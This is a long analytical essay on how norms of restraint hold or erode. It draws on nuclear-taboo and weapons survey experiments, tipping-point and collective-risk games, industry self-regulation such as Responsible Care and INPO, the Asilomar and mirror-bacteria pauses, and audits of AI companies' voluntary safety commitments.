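### How defenders of the taboo reply

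Carpenter and Montgomery (2020), in *The Stopping Power of Norms*, repeated part of the Iran experiment and attributed its result to the forced choice between the bombing and the ground war. When people could answer in their own words, most rejected both. These respondents proposed negotiation, withdrawal or air attacks on military targets, according to UMass Amherst. More than 80 percent agreed that civilians should never be the object of attack. People who had to think about law and ethics before deciding were much less likely to approve the strike.

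The last finding also partly supports the sceptics, because a prohibition that people apply only after a reminder is weaker than one they take for granted. But real decisions about war usually involve lawyers, officers and journalists who can give that reminder, and the Iran scenario left them out.

Carpenter and Montgomery also found the reverse effect. People who had just considered bombing the Iranian city were much more likely to say that bombing civilians was legal than people who answered the legal question first. A government that talks about an attack as a practical option might weaken the norm in the same way.

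Another reply is that Tannenwald's claim was mainly about leaders, who had to live with the consequences of their decisions. Survey respondents do not, and they are judging a scenario in which the strike is certain to end the war. American officials considering nuclear use in Korea and Vietnam had no such certainty.

Ordinary polls suggest a much stronger norm than these experiments do. In a survey of 1,500 Americans that UMass Amherst describes, 83 percent said it should never be legal to launch another nuclear strike on a populated area. Battistelli and Farruggia argue that a standard survey records people's reasoned opinions in the abstract, while a scenario draws out their emotional attitudes. If so, polls are a better guide to the rule people endorse, and scenarios are a better guide to the pressure a leader would face in a war.

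Lawfare tests defenders' claim of a nuclear taboo against the strict meaning of the word and concludes that no taboo exists. This seems right for the American public. Most people start out opposed to using nuclear weapons, but many change their minds when enough American lives or a large military advantage is at stake. Paul's term, "a tradition of non-use", describes that attitude better than "taboo" does.

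### Comparing weapons

Studies that cover only nuclear weapons cannot show whether people object to those weapons in particular or to mass killing in general. In *The lesser evil?* (2023), Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf therefore gave British and American adults a story about a war with North Korea in which the allies had already destroyed its nuclear and chemical weapons. Each respondent read about only one type of attack. Among the 2,138 people who passed the attention checks, 43 percent of those who read about conventional bombing approved of it, compared with 21 percent for a nuclear strike and 14 percent for a chemical one. Changing the expected number of civilian deaths did not significantly affect approval.

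Respondents rejected chemical weapons even though they knew nuclear weapons would kill more people. In a follow-up survey of 596 people, most judged the two equally immoral. But more than twice as many associated "rogue states" with chemical weapons as with nuclear ones, and 60 percent associated nuclear weapons more closely with modern, powerful countries. People seem to have judged the weapons partly by what sort of country uses them, as March and Olsen's logic of appropriateness would suggest.

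In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) compared six kinds of weapon. In January 2023 they asked 1,046 American adults about hypothetical strikes on a munitions factory in Russia or China, both of which were described as fighting Japan. Each respondent judged ten pairs of strikes. The researchers randomly varied the target country, the weapon, the chance of success and the number of deaths to estimate each feature's effect separately. The table gives the average change in approval on a scale from 1 to 5.

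| Change in the strike | Change in approval |
|---|---|
| Nuclear instead of conventional | −0.91 |
| Biological instead of conventional | −0.76 |
| Chemical instead of conventional | −0.73 |
| Cluster munitions instead of conventional | −0.24 |
| Cyber instead of conventional | +0.06 (not significant) |
| "Many" deaths instead of "some" | −0.33 |
| "A massive amount" of deaths instead of "some" | −0.57 |
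| 95% chance of success instead of 65% | +0.18 |

Allison and colleagues call casualties the strongest influence. Casualties were very important to 71 percent of respondents, by their own account, compared with 58 percent for the type of weapon. Yet approval fell more when the weapon changed from conventional to nuclear than when the deaths rose from "some" to "a massive amount". People may have cared more about the type of weapon than they realised, although the comparison depends on how many deaths they took those words to mean.

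The differences between the three weapons of mass destruction were small. Nuclear and chemical weapons were 0.14 standard deviations apart, while each of the three was more than half a standard deviation from conventional weapons. Smetana and colleagues found chemical weapons less acceptable than nuclear weapons, and Allison and colleagues found the opposite. The order may depend on the enemy, since Russia and China could retaliate with nuclear weapons and North Korea, as described in the scenario, could not. But both studies found a wide gap between these weapons and conventional ones, even when the death toll was the same.

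Using nuclear weapons lowered approval of a strike by 1.11 points when it would kill "some" people and by 0.70 when it would kill "a massive amount". This is the best experimental evidence for a norm against the weapon itself, because people who objected only to the likely destruction should have been less bothered by a small nuclear strike. However, approval of the deadliest strikes was already near the bottom of the scale, so it had less room to fall.

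People still took effectiveness into account. A better chance of success raised approval of a nuclear strike by about 0.15 points, roughly half the increase for a conventional strike. When a nuclear strike had a 95 percent chance of success and a non-nuclear strike had a 65 percent chance, respondents chose the non-nuclear strike 76 percent of the time. In *Atomic Aversion*, only about half to three-fifths of respondents chose the less effective conventional strike.

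Fear of retaliation could explain part of that difference, because al-Qaeda had no nuclear weapons. Allison and colleagues doubt that this fear explains the ranking of weapons, since about 87 percent of respondents expected a significant counterattack whether the strike was conventional or chemical. But they did not ask how severe respondents expected the counterattack to be. Someone who expects retaliation in either case may still fear a nuclear counterattack more than a conventional one.

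### After the invasion of Ukraine

Russia's nuclear threats since 2022 may have changed these attitudes. *Investigating the strength of the “nuclear taboo” after Russia's invasion of Ukraine* (2026) tested this by repeating several older experiments with 13,200 respondents in the United States, Britain, France, Israel and India. This is a better test than a new survey because the earlier results provide a pre-war baseline. The researchers presented the project at a conference in June 2026, but the abstract describes the comparison without giving its result.

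Results from smaller studies differ. *Hawks in the making?* surveyed the same Europeans in September 2020 and June 2022, and found them more willing to use nuclear weapons after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too*, from Peace Research Center Prague, found that Russian public support for using them against NATO countries stayed stable. A June 2024 experiment in Arms Control Association's *What the Russian Public Thinks About the Use of Nuclear Weapons* found that 64 percent of Russians rejected a demonstration strike and 71 percent rejected a strike on a military target in Ukraine. People in an authoritarian state at war may be cautious about what they tell pollsters, but their answers do not suggest that the government's threats had persuaded most of them.

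### Whether officials listen

Public attitudes can restrain a government only if officials take account of them. *Atomic Responsiveness* (2025), by Smetana, Sukin, Herzog and Vranka, tested this on British parliamentarians and on British and American government employees. The researchers told them about different levels of public support for a nuclear strike and compared their answers in three scenarios.

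In the first scenario, Iran had carried out a chemical attack. Participants who read that the public favoured a nuclear response were significantly more likely to endorse one and to expect their country to launch one. In the second, North Korea had already used a nuclear weapon. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* reports that public support influenced British officials in this case but had no significant effect on American officials or British parliamentarians. In the third, a crisis between India and Pakistan, participants found India's nuclear threats more credible if the Indian public supported them.

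Officials' restraint therefore depends partly on what they think the public will accept, so a hawkish public could weaken it. This is consistent with Paul's emphasis on reputation. In Oxford DPIR's *Lauren Sukin publishes new article exploring who really shapes nuclear decision-making*, Sukin said that once someone has broken the taboo, strategic considerations may dominate and the public may be less able to restrain officials.

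In American experiments, though, military officers, strategists, and citizens who knew or cared more about nuclear weapons were much less willing than ordinary citizens to support nuclear use. Surveys of the general public may therefore understate how restrained a president's advisers would be. But few of these advisers would make the final decision, and no experiment can reproduce the fear and anger of a real attack.

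### How a minority changes a convention

Survey experiments measure what people think at one moment. To see how a shared practice changes, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, had 194 people play an online naming game in ten separate groups. In each round, the computer paired players at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. Each player proposed a name for it without knowing the other's choice. The two earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Nobody could see what the whole group was doing, but each group soon settled on one name.

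The researchers then added confederates, who used the same new name whatever their partners did. Confederates who made up less than 25 percent of a group did not change its convention. When they made up 25 percent or more, most of the others adopted the new name.

Centola and colleagues explain the threshold with a model in which people choose a name based on the names they encountered in recent rounds. A simplified version shows why a few extra activists can matter so much. In this version, each ordinary member of a large group remembers their last twelve meetings and uses whichever name was more common, tossing a coin if there is a tie.

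- If 20 percent of the group always use the new name, about 1 percent of the ordinary members will have met it often enough by chance to switch. They make the name slightly more common, but its share settles at about 21 percent.
- If 25 percent always use it, about 3 percent of the ordinary members switch at first. Others then meet the new name more often and switch too, and this continues until everyone uses it.

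The tipping point in this version is about 24 percent. A longer memory would raise it, because chance runs of meetings with the new name would be rarer. So the tipping point is not always 25 percent, even in naming games.

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) found more evidence of this by having language models play the game. The models earned points for matching and remembered only their recent rounds. Each population developed a shared name without central direction, and a committed minority could overturn it. The size of the minority needed varied widely with the model and with how strongly the population favoured the established name. Populations also drifted towards particular names even when a model tested alone had shown no preference. A group of AI agents could therefore settle on a practice that nobody would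 have predicted from testing one of them.

### Why the 25 percent figure does not apply to restraint

In the naming game, players lose money by using a different name from everyone else, so once most have switched, the rest have a reason to follow. A developer, by contrast, may gain customers, investors and a lead by continuing to build after its rivals have stopped. The confederates also lost nothing by persisting, because they worked for the researchers, whereas a company that held back alone could lose money for as long as it held back.

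Suppose that in the same simplified model the new practice is restraint, and people face an assurance game: each does best to hold back if the other side does too, but is worse off holding back if the other side builds. People would then want more assurance before they switched. If each person holds back only when at least nine of their last twelve partners did, the committed minority has to be about 48 or 49 percent of the group instead of 24. In a prisoner's dilemma, no committed minority is large enough, because each person does better by building even if everyone else holds back.

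In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021) studied groups whose members' preferences gradually shifted, so that the group would have earned more under a new norm. Anyone who changed early, however, paid a penalty for not conforming. A threshold model of the kind Granovetter proposed correctly predicted whether a group would abandon the old norm in 96 percent of cases.

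Many groups stayed with a norm that had become harmful. This happened even when the participants set the penalty themselves, because they set it too high. Helping everyone understand the benefits of change got most groups to switch. The people who changed first tended to dislike conformity and to be more willing to take risks, which fits Finnemore and Sikkink's picture of norm entrepreneurs. If AI developers treat fast releases as normal, the same pressure to conform could keep them racing even after most preferred a slower pace.

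Experiments on shared dangers resemble restraint more closely, because each player gains by leaving the sacrifice to others. In *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) gave each member of a six-person group 40 euros. Members could pay into a common fund over ten rounds. If the fund fell short of 120 euros, everyone risked losing whatever they had kept.

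| Risk of losing everything | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 |

A player who paid a fair share of 20 euros in a successful group kept 20 for certain. If nobody paid, each player would keep an average of 4 euros when the risk was 90 percent, 20 when it was 50 percent and 36 when it was 10 percent. Greater danger produced more restraint, as the formal models predict, but half the groups still failed at the 90 percent risk, where success would have left everyone far better off.

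In *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups of players usually avoided disaster when they knew exactly how much they had to give up, and usually failed when they knew only the range in which that amount lay. Each player could then hope that giving up a little less would still be enough. AI developers face this harder version of the problem, because nobody knows how capable a model would have to be to cause a catastrophe.

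### Support for limits on AI when a rival does not hold back

In a Gallup survey published in September 2025, 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. But the question did not mention a rival without such rules, so their answer may resemble that of the 83 percent who said they would never allow a nuclear strike on a populated area.

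The closest experiments on rivalry are older. *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (Michael Horowitz, 2016) varied what Americans read about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Participants were significantly more supportive of developing these weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so. They were also much more willing to use the weapons to protect American troops, the same concern that raised support for nuclear strikes in the Iran scenarios.

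Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe (2019) tested the opposite kind of message in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, using a 2018 survey of 2,000 adults. They asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, and whether it should cooperate with China to avoid an arms race, even if that meant giving up some advantages. People who first read about the dangers of an arms race agreed more with cooperation than with investment. A message about danger can increase support for restraint, but this experiment did not test whether that support would last if people learned that China had refused to cooperate.

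Both experiments took place before people had used systems like ChatGPT, and neither asked about a pause in training or a limit on releases. The best behavioural evidence still comes from the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, in which people were more likely to choose unsafe development after an opponent had done so.

Public aversion may also do little to restrain the use of AI for hacking. Respondents in the study by Allison and colleagues approved of cyber attacks at least as much as conventional ones, even when both killed the same number of people in the story. A developer that withholds a model because the model can break into computer systems may therefore get less public support than a government that refuses to use poison gas.

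## Restraint by industries and scientists before AI

The weapons cases involve governments, but most promises of restraint in AI come from companies. These companies have to keep their promises for years while rivals compete for their customers, investors and staff. Chemical manufacturers and nuclear utilities made comparable promises in the 1980s, and researchers have measured what followed. Biologists have also agreed to postpone experiments that some of them wanted to do.

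### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The accident damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry, because most Americans did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. In 1989 the industry's American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to join.

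Members accepted ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices, such as those for preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. The codes required no specific cut in emissions. Each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress and reported to the association once a year, much as companies do under today's frontier safety frameworks. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled none in the first decade.

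King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the Responsible Care programme worked. American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government since 1987, and King and Lenox collected these reports for 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, for the years up to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, estimated what a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level. Between 130 and 160 of the firms belonged to Responsible Care, and these owned about a third of the plants.

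In the main analyses, members improved significantly more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox ran a stricter analysis that compared each firm or plant with itself over time. But that method can estimate the effect of membership only from firms that joined or left during the period, and most did neither. The data therefore give good reason to doubt that the programme sped up its members' improvement, and weaker reason to think it slowed them down.

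The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the same years. A member could truthfully have reported large cuts, and only the comparison with non-members shows why crediting them to Responsible Care would have been misleading.

### Free riding and adverse selection

An industry's good reputation benefits all its firms, including those that do nothing to earn it. If an industry has ten equal firms, and a clean-up that costs one firm $3 million improves the industry's reputation by an amount worth $10 million, the firm that pays gets back only $1 million. It does better to let others clean up, which economists call free riding. A firm with 40 percent of the industry would get back $4 million and might pay for the clean-up alone. This may be why large, well-known firms that concentrated on chemicals were more likely to join Responsible Care.

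Firms that polluted more than others of their size and type were also more likely to join. This is adverse selection, in which a programme that does not check its members attracts those that most need the protection it provides. After an accident, a member could point to the codes as evidence that it had not been negligent. Membership may also have created moral hazard by reducing the pressure on a firm to improve. However, members may have appeared to pollute more partly because they reported their emissions more carefully.

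Expelling members might keep out firms that join to shield themselves from criticism. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) describes a comparison by Lenox and Jennifer Nash of four trade-association programmes, covering more than 4,000 firms. Only the programmes with a history of expelling members avoided attracting the worst polluters. With just four programmes, some other difference between them could explain this. The comparison also doesn't show whether firms improved after joining.

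The evidence on audits is better, because Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory from 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents in a sample of 1,136 plants. King became more optimistic. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he credits the industry with adding audits and discipline in response to his criticism, and thinks these helped. The two later studies tested the audits more directly, and their results count against his view of them. Auditors who certify that a company has a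 management system may not be checking whether the company pollutes less.

Responsible Care may have done more to prevent accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001, before the audits began. They estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 percent. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was only 0.66, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The same two economists found that membership raised pollution by about 16 percent. One plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its own workers, whereas most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. If so, voluntary programmes work best where firms already have a selfish reason to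 comply.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American nuclear utilities went much further after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. That December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants.

By about 2010, INPO was inspecting every American nuclear site once every two years. Its teams had about 20 members. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from utilities for up to two years, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that inspection alone. They spent two weeks at the site watching people work, including how operators handled simulated emergencies, and several more weeks preparing for the visit and writing up their findings. INPO then gave the site a grade from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

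Each year, INPO's president read out every site's grade to the utilities' chief executives in a private room. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, quote one executive who called this "management by embarrassment". Executives with the best grades received praise and a plaque, and those with the worst had to discuss their problems in front of their peers.

Poor grades also raised a utility's insurance premiums. The utilities bought insurance from a company they owned jointly, which looked at the grades and charged safer plants less. It also expected its customers to belong to INPO. A utility that left INPO would have had to show that it had equally good oversight, and would probably have lost its insurance.

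Unlike INPO, the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could close a plant. From 1984 INPO's inspectors repeatedly reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little about them until the NRC ordered the plant to shut down in 1987. A panel of industry executives convened by INPO then condemned the company's plan for restarting the plant, and several of the company's top managers lost their jobs. People in the industry remember this as proof of INPO's power, but it is equally good evidence that peer pressure needed a regulator behind it, because the private warnings had failed for more than two years.

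*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) takes its title from a remark about nuclear utilities by Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". Another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against nuclear power and closed every plant, because the country had other ways to make electricity. Each utility therefore had a selfish reason to care how the others ran their reactors. Chemical companies also shared a reputation, but nobody expected the country to give up chemicals.

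INPO's grades are secret, unlike the compliance scores that outsiders now publish for AI companies. In its early years INPO sent its reports to the whole industry, hoping to shame poor performers. Rees found that the inspectors wrote these reports in very diplomatic language because chief executives were nervous about what they might reveal. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner, and its officials say discussions became franker. Secrecy may have made the inspectors more honest with the utilities, but it prevented the public from judging whether INPO was too lenient.

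American nuclear plants became safer and more reliable after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Taylor and Wolak cite research showing that unplanned shutdowns became less frequent, especially at the plants that had been most prone to them. Plants produced less than half of their maximum possible output in the early 1970s and about 91 percent in 2010. No American plant has had as serious an accident since 1979.

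It is hard to say how much of this was due to INPO. Every nuclear utility belongs to it, so researchers can't compare members with non-members the way King and Lenox did. The NRC also changed its oversight after the accident, experienced companies bought plants from less experienced ones, and state regulators began paying utilities more for keeping their reactors running. INPO's Jeff Place gives the plants' own staff most of the credit in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). INPO changed the management of at least one dangerous plant, Peach Bottom, but nobody has measured its effect on the whole industry.

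The utilities also had less to gain from cutting corners than AI developers do. Regulators set most of their prices, and the utilities seldom competed for the same customers, so one could teach another to run a reactor safely without losing business. Taylor and Wolak worried that this was changing. By 2011 some plants sold electricity on open markets, where a unit of electricity that cost about $15 to produce could briefly sell for $3,000. This gave owners a reason to keep a reactor running despite doubts about its safety.

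AI developers are only partly exposed to one another's failures. A disaster caused by one company's model could bring strict laws for all of them, but after a smaller failure, its customers might just move to a rival. An AI equivalent of INPO would also face the problem that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control, because engineers who inspected a competitor's models could use what they learned to help their own employers catch up.

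### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and other scientists warned Berg that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer. He postponed the experiment.

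In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and joining DNA from tumour-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had helped invent the technique. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, the signatories were critical adopters because they were among the people best able to do the experiments.

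About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They replaced the pause with a scale of precautions. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. Scientists would continue to defer a few of the most dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Universities that ignored the guidelines could lose their grants. When Martin Cline of the University of California tried an unapproved genetic treatment on two patients abroad in 1980, the NIH took away some of his funding.

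Berg later wrote that scientists universally observed the pause. He was not a neutral judge, but scientists would have found it hard to benefit from breaking the pause, because they get credit for an experiment only by publishing it. They also gave up little by observing it, because it lasted about eight months, applied to all of them at once, and came before any company sold products made with the technique.

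The agreement scientists reached at the Asilomar conference did not restrain governments that worked in secret. Soviet scientists attended while their government was building up a secret biological weapons programme that went on to use genetic engineering. Agreement among researchers who want to publish is therefore weak evidence about what a state will do in a closed laboratory.

The NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1979. By then researchers had tested one of the feared dangers by putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. The virus was far less infectious in this form than on its own.

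### Mirror-image bacteria

Many molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Natural proteins use the left-handed form of their building blocks, and DNA uses right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and other organisms that limit the numbers of ordinary bacteria might also be unable to attack it.

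In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that a mirror bacterium could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and that stopping its spread might be impossible. They recommended that nobody create one unless new evidence showed it would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. They thought making one was at least a decade away. Some of them had been working towards making one, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up her research on building a mirror cell.

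The call gained support quickly. Scientists discussed it at international meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium that year, though the recommendation was not legally binding.

By 2025 much of the argument was about which research to restrict. Individual mirror molecules could make good drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that cells use to build proteins, would make such molecules much easier to produce, but it would also be an important step towards a mirror bacterium. Some chemists who work on mirror molecules fear that a broad ban would end useful research to prevent a remote danger. Most of those involved accept that nobody should make the bacterium itself, so their disagreement is what Deitelhoff and Zimmermann call a dispute over application.

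Like the 1899 ban on gas shells, the norm against making mirror bacteria came before anyone had done what it forbids. Nobody can yet make or sell a mirror bacterium, so scientists lose little by holding back, and the norm has not faced a serious test. Unlike the gas ban, it came early enough for funders to refuse to pay for the intermediate steps, which may keep the temptation from ever arising. AI developers, by contrast, are discussing limits on products that already earn them billions of dollars.

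### Drift without a decision

An organisation can also lose a safety standard without anyone choosing to drop it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in her 1996 study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven crew members.

Rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to keep hot gas from escaping through the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. The design allowed for no damage to them, but after several early flights engineers found that gas had eroded the rubber. Each time, the shuttle had returned safely. Engineers and managers studied the damage, concluded that it was tolerable, and approved the next flight. When the damage grew worse, they compared it with what they had already accepted instead of with the original design.

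The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued that the seals might fail in the freezing weather forecast for the morning, but they could not prove it. Earlier in the programme, engineers had needed to show that a flight was safe, but by 1986 anyone who wanted to stop one had to show that it was unsafe. In Vaughan's account, the people who approved the launch had followed the rules and sincerely thought that the shuttle was safe, rather than knowingly risking lives to keep to a schedule.

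Emilio Barkett and three colleagues applied this idea to AI developers in September 2026, in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. They also examined the Three Mile Island accident and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, and identified four causes of drift that they think are present in AI companies:

- Competition makes safety work look like delay. As at NASA, people who want to wait have to justify themselves to people who want to release.
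- A model that passes its tests and causes no disaster seems to confirm that the tests were good enough, and the company then expects to release the next, more capable model on similar evidence.
- Safety staff, product staff and executives work separately, so a warning may never reach the person who could act on it.
- Outside checks are weak. Boeing's own employees did much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX for the government, and AI companies similarly define and run most of the tests that are supposed to constrain them.

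Barkett and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the argument. They chose three organisations because each had a well-documented disaster, so the cases can't show how often drift ends in disaster. Many organisations probably relax a rule and come to no harm, and some are right to relax it. Engineers could measure the erosion of an O-ring, whereas AI researchers often disagree about whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning. AI companies also worry about these risks more openly than NASA or Boeing did, although the engineers at Morton Thiokol were worried too.

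The main difficulty is telling whether people relaxed a restraint because they learned it was less necessary than they had thought or because they got used to the risk. The NIH relaxed its guidelines on recombinant DNA after years without an accident, much as NASA came to accept O-ring damage on the space shuttle after earlier flights survived it. But the NIH also had results from experiments designed to find the danger, while NASA relied much more on the survival of those flights.

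Barkett and colleagues suggest looking for this difference in the successive versions of companies' safety policies. A company that is learning should change its policy after new findings about safety, while one that is drifting should loosen its policy after a rival's release. The comparison would be useful, but it could miss the kind of drift that destroyed *Challenger*, because staff can accept weaker and weaker evidence that a model meets the policy while its wording stays the same.

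## Audits of what AI companies promised and did

King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because American law made chemical plants report their toxic emissions. Nobody collects comparable figures from AI developers, so auditors have mostly compared the companies' promises with what the companies choose to publish. Most of these audits cover the promises made to the White House in 2023 and those made at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

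### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, among them Adobe, IBM and Nvidia, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to:

- test their models for dangerous abilities, using both their own staff and outside experts
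- share information about risks with governments and one another
- protect the weights of unreleased models
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- mark sound and images made by AI
- publish their models' capabilities, limitations and suitable uses
- study risks to society, such as bias and threats to privacy
- apply AI to large problems such as climate change and cancer.

The companies said they would keep these promises until regulations on the same subjects came into force. None of the eight promises sets conditions, including test results, under which a company should not build or release a model.

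The Seoul commitments of May 2024 go further. The twenty companies that eventually signed promised to publish a frontier safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Each framework would set thresholds of intolerable risk and explain what the company would do if a model reached one. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) also commits the companies "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot "keep risks below the thresholds".

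This promise covers building as well as releasing, and it applies even if a company's rivals continue. But each company sets its own thresholds, consulting its government "as appropriate", and decides whether its own safeguards are good enough. It may also change its approach, as long as it publishes its reasons.

### Scores on the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's wording, and scored all 16 companies. They counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

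The mean score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated content, with a mean of 92 percent. This overstates their performance, because half of them made no models that produce sound or images and received the points automatically. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps to sell the models. Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that they had tested for every kind of risk the White House listed. They were also the only companies with evidence of sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

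The lowest scores were for securing model weights. The mean was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper is inconsistent about Palantir, and the mean rises to 23 percent if that company gets full marks instead of zero.)

Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, so a company could score zero without breaking one. Only the commitment on public reporting was a promise to publish anything. A company might guard its weights well and say little about it, because a detailed description would help thieves. The 17 percent score for weight security is therefore poor evidence that the weights were unprotected. Eight companies scored zero on rewards for reporting flaws. Silence is harder to excuse there, because a reward can't attract reports if nobody has heard of it.

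A mark for compliance can also be misleading. Meta received one for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The six highest-scoring companies all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 and that Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its members have agreed to share information about risks, and it publishes technical reports on how to carry out safety frameworks. The six members averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. Companies that signed the commitments in July 2023 also scored higher than those that signed in September, averaging 69 percent compared with 45 percent.

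These two results are largely the same result, because all six Forum members signed in July 2023 and the only other company to sign then was Inflection, which scored 37 percent. Forum membership also directly earned companies at least one of the 30 marks, since the White House had asked them to join a body that shares information on risks. One mark accounts for about 3 points of a 34-point gap.

Neither result shows that signing early or joining the Forum changed what a company did. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signers' practices were already closer to the commitments. King and Lenox compared members of Responsible Care with non-members over several years, but every company in the AI study had signed, and the researchers scored each one only once, so the scores can't show what any of them would have done without the pledge. A developer that tested its models only to reassure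 business customers would have earned the same score as one that tested them because of the pledge. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges state what evidence would show that a company had kept them, and that companies report after about six months on what they did and whether the pledge changed it.

### Who published a framework

Twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories had published a frontier safety framework by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices, so METR counted neither.

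According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. Both companies had promised to publish one, so failing to do so breached their commitments. The commitments set no penalty for missing the deadline.

### Grading the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the non-profit SaferAI graded the twelve frameworks against risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They used 65 weighted criteria in four groups of equal weight: how a company identifies risks, how it measures them against set limits, how it reduces them, and who inside the company makes and checks the decisions. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion, giving less credit for "we may consider"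 than for "we will".

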